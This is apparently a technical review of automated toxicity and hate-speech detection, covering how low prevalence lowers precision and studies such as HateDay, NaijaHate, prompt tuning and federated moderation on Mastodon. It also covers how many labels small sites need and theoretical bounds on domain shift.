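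In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. They therefore prioritise a low false-positive rate when tuning their prompts, while requiring a minimum recall.

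The same arithmetic affects studies that use a model to estimate how much abuse a forum contains. The model in the table would flag 5.5% of comments when only 0.7% are abusive, nearly eight times too many. A standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, recovers the true value as (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), but it is only reliable if the false-positive rate *f* is known very accurately. If a researcher used 4.5% instead of the true 5%, the estimated prevalence would be 1.4%, twice the true value.

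The same formula applies to large language models. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet labelled 60,668 comments, of which 7.5% were positive according to the reference labels. Its recall was 0.745 and its false-positive rate was 0.232, which gives a precision of about 0.21. A second version, with its cutoff set to flag only 7.5% of the comments, had a recall and a precision of 0.38.

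All of this assumes pure label shift, in which only the prevalence of abusive comments changes. In practice, moving a model to a new corpus also changes the harmless comments, and sometimes this helps. For example, ToxiCR raised far fewer false alarms on GitHub than expected from its results on its own corpus.

### HateDay

Measuring precision at a realistic prevalence requires a large random sample. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed the retweets and drew 240,000 tweets at random, in twelve samples of 20,000. Four samples came from countries where Twitter is mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The other eight each covered one language: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Turkish, Arabic or Indonesian. Three annotators labelled each tweet as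 hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label counted. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The HateDay study tested the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, Perspective's "identity attack" score, and two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. The language models were simply asked whether a tweet was hateful. The study ran each model on HateDay, on a mix of the published hate speech datasets for the language or country, and on HateCheck.

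*HateCheck* (2020), whose test sentences Khurana and colleagues also used, has 29 functional tests, each of one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs or "I hate immigrants". The other eleven contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as "I love immigrants" or a denunciation of hate speech that quotes it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to other languages, but not Indonesian or Turkish. It leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of its languages.

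Over all models and places, the mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Perspective was the best model on HateDay in seven of the eight languages and close to the best in German. These are its scores, with Llama's for comparison:

| Language | Perspective, academic | Perspective, HateCheck | Perspective, HateDay | Llama 3.1, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
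| Arabic | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| German | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Indonesian | 0.66 | – | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Turkish (unsupported) | 0.31 | – | 0.07 | 0.03 |

In the country samples, the best scores were 0.43 for India, 0.31 for Nigeria, 0.12 for the United States and 0.09 for Kenya.

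The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models because Tonneau and colleagues asked each model the same question about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That score can take only four values, so it ranks 20,000 tweets very coarsely. The samples also contain few hateful tweets, only 31 for Kenya, and all the tweets come from one platform on one day. The classifiers are those available in August 2024.

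### How much of the gap is prevalence?

Average precision falls as abusive comments become rarer, even if the model ranks comments equally well, so the drop from 40% to 9.4% does not by itself show that the model ranks them less well. About 31% of the posts in the English academic datasets are hateful, against 0.4% of the English tweets in HateDay. By the odds formula, a precision of 0.59 at 31% prevalence becomes 0.013 at 0.4%. Perspective's average precision on the English tweets was 0.10.

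The conversion is rough because average precision combines many thresholds, and precision at the strictest ones drops less when prevalence falls. Still, prevalence alone could account for the whole English drop. Perspective even seems to have separated hateful from harmless tweets better in HateDay than in the academic data. That would make sense, since collecting posts by keyword brings in harmless posts that resemble hate, while most random tweets look nothing like it. Reporting ROC AUC on both sets would have helped settle the question.

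The HateCheck score is inflated for the same reason. Because 18 of its 29 tests are hateful, even a random ranking would have an average precision of roughly 60 to 70%. HateCheck is useful for finding which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong, but its overall score is a poor guide to performance on a live site.

Low prevalence is only part of the reason scores fall, because models also mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each HateDay sample were offensive but not hateful, such as an insult aimed at one person. In five of the twelve samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in this group. Offensive tweets are between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so a model that confuses the two raises many false alarms on a random sample. Other false alarms came from tweets that quote hate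 speech and from replies that make no sense without the surrounding conversation.

Hatred of political groups ("Greens are vermin") was also over-represented among the tweets the models missed in ten of the twelve samples, and it makes up as much as 66% of the hate in the German one. Few academic datasets cover it. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets in the academic datasets with those in HateDay and found that detection was better in places where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance.

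This is weak evidence that the choice of targets matters more than the amount of data. It rests on twelve data points, and India, which has the best score, also has the highest prevalence. Perspective, the best model in ten of the twelve places, was trained mostly on comments sent to its own service, so the targets in academic datasets can't have affected it much. Concept shift also partly explains the scores on political tweets, because many definitions of hate speech do not include political groups among the protected targets.

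### A narrower definition and a larger model

A second annotation of tweets from the same day addresses some of these doubts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, used a definition based on Twitter's policy, which does not list political affiliation. They labelled 540,000 tweets, including 30,000 random ones for each of eight languages and four countries. In the random samples for the languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. At such rates, even careful annotators can distort the result: if they wrongly called 0.1% of harmless tweets hateful, a third of the "hateful" tweets would be mistakes. Tonneau therefore rechecked every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

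The best average precision was still low, ranging from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French. Prevalence is similar in these two languages (0.5% and 0.6%), so the gap must have other causes, the obvious one being that Perspective doesn't support Turkish. Under the new definition, the local classifier for Nigeria, which had scored 0.31 on HateDay, did no better than Perspective's 0.05. Its training labels followed a definition close to HateDay's, so much of its earlier lead may have come from that match.

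This time, Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a far larger model than the two in HateDay, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. It reached high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence. A better prompt might remove some of the false alarms. But at a prevalence of 0.29% and a recall of 0.8, a model must flag no more than about one in 430 harmless tweets for half of its flags to be correct.

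### NaijaHate

In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) studied how much local training data helps at a realistic prevalence of hate speech. They annotated 35,976 tweets by users in Nigeria, including a random sample of 30,000 for testing. Only 49 tweets in that sample (0.16%) were hateful.

The researchers built the first part of the training data by searching for hateful keywords and the names of communities that people often attack, then labelling 1,607 tweets. They built the second part with active learning, in which a model helps choose what people label next. They trained a BERT model on the keyword sample, ran it on 100 million tweets, labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth, and added these to the training data. After 25 rounds they had 2,405 usable new examples. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained none of the search terms,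 compared with 72.5% in the active learning sample and 94% in the random one.

A model trained on both samples had an average precision of 0.83 on held-out tweets from the training data and 0.34 on the random sample. Models trained elsewhere did far worse:

| Model | Held-out training data | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on Nigerian tweets, trained on NaijaHate | 0.83 | 0.34 |
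| Trained on US posts (HateXplain) | 0.84 | 0.006 |
| Perspective | – | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 0.03 |

Prevalence affects the first row as it does HateDay, since more than a quarter of the training tweets are hateful. But it doesn't affect comparisons within the last column, because every model was tested on the same tweets. The classifier trained on US posts gave very high scores to a common Hausa greeting because one word in the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

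To isolate the effect of active learning, Tonneau and colleagues cut the keyword and active learning samples to the same size and the same share of hateful tweets. Training on the active learning sample gave consistently better results on the random sample, with the largest gains for models not pretrained on African languages. The test data has 49 hateful tweets, so the exact scores are uncertain (0.34 has a margin of about 0.045), but the gap between local and foreign training data is far too large to be noise.

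### Can anyone moderate at these rates?

The best NaijaHate model did not exceed 0.5 in both precision and recall at any threshold, and neither did the best model for any language or country in HateDay. A site that used these models to remove tweets automatically would therefore either delete at least as many harmless tweets as hateful ones or leave at least half of the hate online.

Bluesky appears to have chosen to miss more harmful posts in order to mislabel fewer harmless ones. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), 84% of the posts that its moderation service labels are harmful, a category that includes nudity and self-harm as well as abuse. But the service caught only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000 posts. The second figure is much less certain than the first because a sample that small can't contain many harmful posts.

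The alternative is to have people review the comments the model scores highest. The share of all comments they must read is recall × prevalence / precision. On Nigerian Twitter, reading the top 1% would catch 60% of the hateful tweets. A small team could read that many, about 9,200 tweets a day, of which about 900 would be hateful. Catching 76% would take ten times as much reading.

In most of the HateDay samples, reviewing 1% of the tweets would catch only 20 to 40% of the hateful ones. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10%, which for English is 5.1 million tweets a day. The models sort tweets much better than their average precision suggests, since in the 2026 study about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the scores.

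Tonneau and colleagues then simulated what Twitter could have done with the moderators it reported in 2023. They assumed three people review each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, and ranked tweets by a combination of the hate score and the engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes. Those moderators would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, but close to none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have cost 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue in one version of the simulation and 7.9% in another.

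Reviewing tweets by engagement takes less work than trying to find every hateful tweet, because two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes and 11% got four-fifths of it. But the simulation uses the same ten minutes of engagement both to rank the tweets and to measure what the moderators prevented, and that engagement had already happened by the time anyone could rank them. The estimate holds only if the tweets that get the most engagement in the first ten minutes also attract most of the later attention.

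## What does a small training set do to a model?

A site that finds public corpora too different from its own comments can label some of its own, but usually only a few hundred or a few thousand. At a realistic prevalence, only a small fraction of those are toxic. A model trained on so few examples may memorise words that happen to occur in them, or flag nothing, and two training runs on the same data can give very different results. The site may not notice these problems because it has few toxic comments left to test on.

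### Thirty toxic comments

Suppose a forum labels 1,000 random comments and finds that 3% of them, or 30, are toxic. The 3:1:1 split that Wulczyn and colleagues used leaves 18 toxic comments for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. (That is if the team makes sure each set gets its share. Plain shuffling could put anywhere from 2 to 10 in the validation set.)

With only six toxic comments in the validation set, recall can take only seven values, and each missed comment lowers it by about 17 points. A model with a true recall of 0.7 would score a perfect 1.0 about 12% of the time and 0.5 or lower about 26% of the time.

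The problem gets worse when a team uses the validation set to choose between models. If ten models all have a true recall of 0.7 and make independent errors, the chance that at least one catches all six toxic comments is 71%, and the team would probably keep that one. Real models tend to miss the same comments, so the chance is lower in practice, but a good validation score is still weak evidence of which model is better.

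Cross-validation lets a team use all 30 comments for both training and testing. The team trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates until it has tested on every comment once. The standard error of a recall *r* measured on *n* toxic comments is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For a recall of 0.7 on 30 comments this is 0.084, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 16 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 320 toxic comments, or nearly 11,000 random ones at this prevalence.

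### Same data, different models

Fine-tuning starts the weights of the added output layer at random values and uses the training examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed, so training the same model on the same comments with another seed gives a somewhat different classifier. The differences can be large when the training set is small. For this reason, *Hate-Alert@DravidianLangTech-EACL2021* (2021), an entry to a contest on offensive language, trained its two best models with ten seeds each and combined the predictions in a weighted average.

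Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested whether small datasets cause this instability. They trained the larger version of BERT on three language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, and counted a run as failed if its accuracy was no better than always choosing the more common class. They then cut each training set to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 random seeds, and many more runs failed than with the full sets.

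But a smaller training set also means less training. With the usual three passes over the data in batches of 16, a model trained on 1,000 examples gets only about 190 steps. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across the three tasks. In the failed runs, the adjustments to the lower layers of the network had shrunk almost to zero, so those layers hardly changed. Training longer with smaller steps fixed most of the problem. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports similar results and identifies a commonly used but flawed version of the training algorithm as another cause.

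This helps small sites, since extra training steps cost much less than extra labels. They still need labels, though. Even the stable runs scored lower with 1,000 examples than with the full data, and runs that fitted the training data equally well still differed on new examples. The smaller BERT, which most toxicity studies use, didn't show this instability.

### Memorising words, or flagging nothing

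A small training set contains many coincidences. Suppose 2,000 words occur exactly once in the forum's 1,000 comments. About 3% of them, or 60, will occur in a toxic comment, and each of those 60 will be a perfect sign of abuse in the training data. A model with 110 million adjustable parameters can easily learn some of these coincidences. *U-GIFT* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting, in which a model trained on too little data relies on noise and outliers.

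A corpus can contain very little evidence about a rare kind of abuse. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) lists the most common words in each category of abuse in ToLD-Br, a corpus of 21,000 tweets. The top ten for xenophobia include the Portuguese words for "people", "still" and "dance", which occur two or three times each. The others are mostly names for people from particular regions of Brazil, and a model could easily mistake these names for insults.

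The opposite failure is a model that labels every comment harmless. Training reduces a penalty called cross-entropy, which for each comment is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that gives every comment a 0.5 probability of being toxic has an average penalty of 0.69. If it learns to output 0.03 for every comment, the penalty drops to 0.13, 81% of the way to zero. Any further reduction has to come from the 18 toxic training comments, and with batches of 16, about 61% of training steps contain none of them. A model that stays at this point has an accuracy of 97% and a macro-F1 of 0.49.

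Lowering the threshold can still make such a model usable if it ranks most toxic comments above harmless ones, but the forum has only six toxic validation comments for choosing the threshold.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots test performance against the number of training examples. The most systematic ones for hate speech come from Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They fine-tuned models on 10 to 2,000 tweets in each of five languages and drew ten random samples at every size, because small samples differ so much. The table gives the average macro-F1 of models pretrained on the language in question, next to the score for flagging nothing (calculated from the share of hateful tweets):

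| Language | Hateful tweets | Flagging nothing | 20 examples | 200 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 42% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese | 32% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 23% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 12% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The first 200 examples bring most of the gain. Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve in which every doubling of the data adds the same amount, about 5.5 points for the Spanish model. On that curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples helps as much as going from 10 to 20. The measured gains shrink faster than on the curve. The Spanish model gained 22 points between 20 and 200 examples and 12 between 200 and 2,000.

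Hateful tweets are rare in the Hindi dataset. A sample of 20 contains two or three, and the model trained on it scores no better than one that flags nothing. A second model, pretrained on many languages, scored only 0.47 after training on 200 Hindi tweets. About 25 of those were hateful, which is close to what the forum in the example has. After training on 200 Italian tweets, about 84 of them hateful, the same model scored 0.70. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the number of toxic examples is probably a better guide to performance than the total number.

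Leite and colleagues got a much higher estimate of how much data a model needs. They trained a multilingual BERT on random subsets of ToLD-Br, from about 1,700 tweets to all 16,800 training tweets, with three samples at each size. With few examples, the model did well only on the non-toxic tweets. As the subsets grew, it found more of the toxic tweets but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. They concluded that reliable results take at least 6,000 examples.

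A lack of toxic examples can't be the whole explanation, because 44% of the tweets in ToLD-Br count as toxic, so even the smallest subset had over 700. One likely reason is noisy labels, since a tweet counts as toxic if any of its three annotators marked it. Requiring two to agree would reduce the number of toxic tweets from 9,255 to 4,424. Another reason may be short training. Leite and colleagues kept their software's default settings, so a tenth of the data probably meant a tenth of the training steps, and that reduction in steps made runs fail for Mosbach and colleagues. The Portuguese model in the table reached 0.67 with 200 tweets from another dataset, so 6,000 is not a general requirement, even for Portuguese.

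A large corpus can still contain few examples of a particular kind of abuse. On the ToLD-Br test set, the full model missed 15 to 20% of the tweets in the four larger categories, but 13 of 19 xenophobic tweets and 8 of 17 racist ones. These two categories had fewer than 130 training examples each. Their miss rates are very uncertain (8 of 17 is 47%, plus or minus 24 points), but the gap is large. Leite and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say that the miss rate is inversely proportional to the size of the category, because the model missed about the same share of misogynistic tweets, with some 370 training examples, as of obscene ones, with over 5,000. When they trained a model to name the category instead of just flagging the tweet, it almost never recognised racism, xenophobia, misogyny or homophobia.

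A more recent curve, for Urdu, starts at 2,868 examples. Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026), in *MUTEX*, trained a multilingual model to mark the toxic words in posts from social media, news sites and YouTube. This is harder than classifying a whole comment, so the scores are lower:

| Training examples | F1 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,868 | 0.535 | 0.028 |
| 5,737 | 0.542 | 0.021 |
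| 8,605 | 0.575 | 0.016 |
| 11,474 | 0.593 | 0.012 |
| 14,342 | 0.600 | 0.009 |

Five times as much data raised F1 by 6.5 points and cut the spread between runs by two thirds. The last fifth of the data added only 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The curve rises most in the middle, though Arshad and colleagues call it logarithmic, and at the smallest sizes the runs differ by more than the gain from one size to the next. The reported sizes are also doubtful, because the largest, 14,342 posts, is the entire corpus and would leave nothing to test on. The training split has 11,474 posts, so if the largest run used all of it, the reported sizes are probably about 25% too high.

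When a model's learning curve flattens, more of the same data would help it little, but it may still not have learned the task. Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on the simple test sentences of Multilingual HateCheck. The Arabic model trained on 2,000 tweets scored 0.72 on tweets from its own dataset but 0.24 on the test sentences, where a model that flags nothing would score 0.23. For a model first trained on 20,000 English examples, adding Arabic tweets even lowered the score on the Arabic test sentences, from 0.60 after 20 tweets to 0.31 after 2,000.

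Röttger and colleagues attribute the effect to narrow data. The Arabic tweets came from a search for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. The Hindi tweets, which had the same effect, came from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. The share of hateful tweets may also have contributed. These two datasets have the smallest shares, while about 70% of the test sentences are hateful, so the models may have learned that hate is rare and become too reluctant to flag anything.

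### When 80 examples seem to be enough

All these curves come from models of roughly BERT's size. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) tested how much data two larger Google models need, T5 XXL (11 billion parameters) and PaLM 62B (62 billion). Fully fine-tuning such models on small datasets can cause overfitting, so the researchers used prompt tuning instead.

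A language model turns each word or word piece of its input into a list of numbers called a vector. In prompt tuning, researchers put a few extra vectors in front of the comment, ten in this study. These start as copies of the vectors for random common words. Training then adjusts them, without requiring them to match any real word, so that the model gives a higher probability to the right answer, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether the comment is hostile. The rest of the model stays fixed. PaLM's vectors have 8,192 numbers each, so training sets 81,920 numbers, compared with 110 million when researchers fine-tune the smaller BERT. One copy of the model can also serve many sites, each with its own ten vectors.

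Mozes and colleagues trained these vectors on 10 to 2,000 examples, with three random seeds. Three of their datasets are messages that crowd workers wrote. For the "adversarial" set, the workers had to write offensive messages that a classifier would rate as safe. Two more contain conversations in which people tried to get a chatbot to say something offensive. The last, the Unhealthy Comment Corpus, has 44,355 comments from the website of the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, with labels for seven attributes such as "hostile" and "sarcastic". The scores are F1 for the offensive class, except for the newspaper comments, where they are ROC AUC averaged over the seven attributes:

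| Dataset | T5, 80 examples | T5, 2,000 | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | BERT, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, standard | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Single messages, adversarial | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Conversations by crowd workers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Chatbot conversations, last 2 turns | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Chatbot conversations, last 4 turns | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 | – |
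| Newspaper comments | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched or beat BERT models trained on many thousands. On the newspaper comments, it scored well above BERT on sarcasm (0.81 against 0.64) but below it on dismissive comments (0.74 against 0.82). Mozes and colleagues report 44,335 training examples for BERT on these comments, but that is about the size of the whole corpus, and their own counts imply about 35,500.

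T5's most dramatic gain was on the adversarial messages, where its F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.91, but it made such a jump on only two of the five datasets. On the chatbot conversations it got slightly worse with more data. Mozes and colleagues attribute T5's low scores to a bias towards the majority class. That can't be quite right, since a model that flagged nothing would have an F1 of 0, not 0.18. It seems at least as likely that T5 flagged everything. That would give an F1 of 0.18 if one message in ten were offensive, and the researchers had trained the vectors on samples that were half offensive. Either way, T5 had learned almost nothing from 80 examples. On the newspaper comments, its ROC AUC was 0.53, close to chance.

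T5 may have had too few training steps to learn much from the small training sets. Both models passed over the data 20 times, but T5 took 32 examples per step and PaLM took 4, so with 80 examples T5 got at most 60 steps and PaLM got 400. In a further experiment on a small set of answers to controversial questions, both models got 1,000 steps, and T5 with 80 examples matched PaLM on two of three attributes. Mozes and colleagues suggest that this task was easier or its labels better, but the extra steps could also explain the result. Part of T5's apparent need for more data may therefore be a need for longer training. Even with 2,000 examples, which gave T5 about 1,250 steps, PaLM still did better on most of the datasets.

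The method also takes more than 80 labels. The researchers used another 500 labelled examples to pick the best version of each prompt. Half of the 80 also had to be positive, and only 2.6% of the newspaper comments are hostile, so a site that labelled comments at random would have to read about 1,500 to find 40 hostile ones. Even then, the model would not yet be a good filter. PaLM's ROC AUC for hostile comments was 0.84 after 80 examples. If its scores follow the same kind of bell curves as in the earlier example of prevalence, then at a threshold that catches half of the hostile comments, only about one flagged comment in seven would be hostile.

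### What the pretrained model already contains

A small number of labels is enough when the pretrained model has already learned most of the distinction. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) show this for chatbot prompts in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. Before a chatbot replies, it scores every item in its vocabulary as a possible first word. Safety training teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so "Sorry" and "Cannot" tend to score higher for a toxic prompt, even when the chatbot goes on to answer it. Hu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these first-word scores, using ToxicChat, the set of prompts to the Vicuna chatbot.

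With Llama 2 as the chatbot and ten training prompts, one of them toxic, the classifier had an average precision of 0.77, better than OpenAI's moderation service (0.63) and the guard model LlamaGuard (0.70). Training on all 5,082 prompts raised this to 0.91. Changing the model behind the classifier made a bigger difference than changing the number of labels. With the full training set, average precision was 0.92 for the larger Llama 2 and 0.63 for GPT-2, an older model without safety training.

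The gains from more labels were less regular at very low false-positive rates. At 0.1%, the classifier caught 14% of the toxic prompts after training on ten examples, 33% after 100, 28% after 1,000 and 43% after the full training set. The test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so this rate allows only about five false alarms, and the dip at 1,000 may be noise. Hu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a one-line question and no examples. It caught 72% of the toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, compared with 87% for the fully trained classifier at the same rate.

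These methods need fewer local labels partly because someone else has already supplied some. Llama 2's refusals reflect its developers' idea of harm, so ten labels work well if the site shares that idea, as ToxicChat apparently did for the most part. Smaller models can also get by with fewer local labels in this way, though the reduction is smaller. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) found in tests on five languages that, with few local labels, models that had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another did much better than models fine-tuned directly.

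Better pretrained models do not reduce the number of labels a site needs for testing. Measuring a recall of 0.7 to within 5 points takes about 320 toxic comments, however many examples the classifier was trained on. A site that uses a large model with few or no training examples now does most of its labelling for the test set.

### Small servers that share their models

Mastodon is a social network similar to Twitter, made up of thousands of independent servers. Volunteers run most of them and set their own rules. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) asked whether each server could train a moderation model on its own posts. They collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers and fine-tuned a separate multilingual BERT for each server on 128 labelled posts, a number they thought a volunteer could label.

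The average macro-F1 for harmful posts was 0.63, with 0.76 on one server and 0.36 on another. About 7.5% of posts were harmful, so 128 posts would contain around ten harmful ones. A model that flagged nothing would score 0.48. The model that scored 0.36 did worse than that, so it must have flagged many harmless posts.

Bin Zia and colleagues then let the servers share what their models had learned, in a system called FedMod:

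1. Each server trains its own model on a few of its own labelled posts.
2. It looks for the two servers whose trending hashtags overlap most with its own.
3. It fetches the parameters of their models, averages them with its own, and continues training from the result.

By default, the servers repeat these steps once a day. They never exchange the labelled posts, so the administrators' decisions stay private. Sharing raised the average macro-F1 to 0.71, or to 0.69 when the servers chose their partners at random. Sharing with ten servers instead of two added about 3 points, and it helped most when each server had labelled only 16 posts.

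The study's main weakness is its labels. Bin Zia and colleagues had no decisions by real administrators, so they counted a post as harmful if Perspective scored it above 0.5 on any of six attributes. All 50 servers therefore had the same definition of harm, although different rules are a main reason for running separate servers. The researchers tried to make up for this by changing some labels. When half the servers used a threshold of 0.8, the others lost very little performance. When a quarter had completely reversed labels, sharing was still slightly better than training alone, but when half did, it was worse.

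Real disagreement probably lies between these two cases, and another of the study's tasks comes closer to it. Mastodon users can put content warnings on their own posts, and they differ on which posts need one. Models predicting these warnings scored 0.53 when each server trained alone and 0.58 with sharing, while a model that never predicted a warning would score about 0.49.

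## How can mismatch and lack of data be told apart?

A model can do badly on a site's comments because it learned from comments unlike them or from too few comments like them, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Guessing wrong wastes money, because another 50,000 Wikipedia comments won't fix a mismatch, and a better-matched public corpus is of little use to a site that only needs 1,000 more labels of its own.

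### A bound on the error elsewhere

The standard theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier *h*, where "error" is the share of comments it gets wrong,

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

- The source error is what an in-domain test estimates.
- The divergence *d* measures how different the two sets of comments look to the type of model in use. Take two classifiers of that type and count how often they disagree on source comments, then on target comments. Half of *d* is the largest gap between these two rates, over all possible pairs. Two classifiers might agree on every Wikipedia comment and disagree whenever someone writes "patzer", and then no amount of Wikipedia data can show which of them is right about chess players.
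- For *λ*, add a classifier's error on the source to its error on the target, and find the classifier with the lowest sum. If the two sites label the same sentences differently, no classifier does well on both, and *λ* is large.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves *λ*. When *h* is wrong about a target comment, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus ½*d*. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound, since *λ* is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*. Covariate shift therefore enters the bound through *d*, and concept shift through *λ*.

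The amount of data appears nowhere in this inequality, because it describes whole distributions. It enters in a second theorem, about a model trained on *m* labelled comments, a share *β* of them from the target. Training gives a weight of *α* to the error on target comments and 1 − *α* to the error on source comments. Without constants and logarithms, the model's target error exceeds the best achievable one by at most about

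√(*C*/*m*) × √(*α*²/*β* + (1 − *α*)²/(1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*)

where *C* is the complexity of the model type. With source data only (*α* = 0), the first part shrinks as *m* grows, but ½*d* + *λ* stays the same however many comments there are. With target data only (*α* = 1), the second part vanishes and √(*C*/*m*) remains. Lack of data is the part of the error that more comments of the same kind would remove, and mismatch is the part they would not.

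According to the bound, source data stop being useful once the site has *C*/(½*d* + *λ*)² labelled comments of its own. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with values close to those of their experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative using 1,600 words and word pairs. With *C* at 1,601 and the mismatch, ½*d* + *λ*, at 0.715, the limit is about 3,130 reviews. Halving the mismatch would quadruple the limit.

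These figures are upper bounds, so the true error may be far lower. For two of the product categories, the divergence alone was well above ½, so the bound allowed a classifier worse than a coin toss. Ben-David and colleagues say their curves are "not meant to be numerical proxies" for the true error, though the bound and error curves had similar shapes. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, attributes the looseness of the bound to the search over all pairs of classifiers, including pairs that training would never produce.

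A further problem is that *λ*, the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on both sites, cannot be estimated without labelled target comments, and a site with enough of those would not need the source data. Ben-David and colleagues ignored *λ* because praise for one product is also praise for another, but a comment that is toxic on one site may not be toxic on another. The bound is also less informative when abuse is rare. A classifier that flags nothing is wrong only on the toxic comments, so *λ* cannot exceed the sum of the two sites' toxicity rates, even if the sites disagree about every insult.

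If one model does well on several datasets, that is evidence that *λ* is small for them. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one of three hate speech datasets (Davidson's, HatEval and HateXplain) and tested it on the other two. Its mean ROC AUC over the six combinations was 0.672. Llama 3 8B, which they prompted but did not train, reached 0.874 on the same test sets. Apparently one idea of hate speech fits all three datasets fairly well, and BERT's low score had mostly other causes. But the study left out most of the merely offensive posts, where definitions of hate speech differ most, and Llama may have seen some of the data in pretraining.

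### Tripling the Wikipedia data

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, separately varied the size, class balance and topics of a training set. They fine-tuned BERT on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, 15,362 of them toxic, and tested it on Founta's tweets and on the sexist and racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy.

Macro-F1 was 0.90, as good as on Wikipedia. The model caught 94% of Founta's abusive tweets but only 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones. The overall score is still high because Founta's abusive tweets make up 72% of the offensive tweets in the test.

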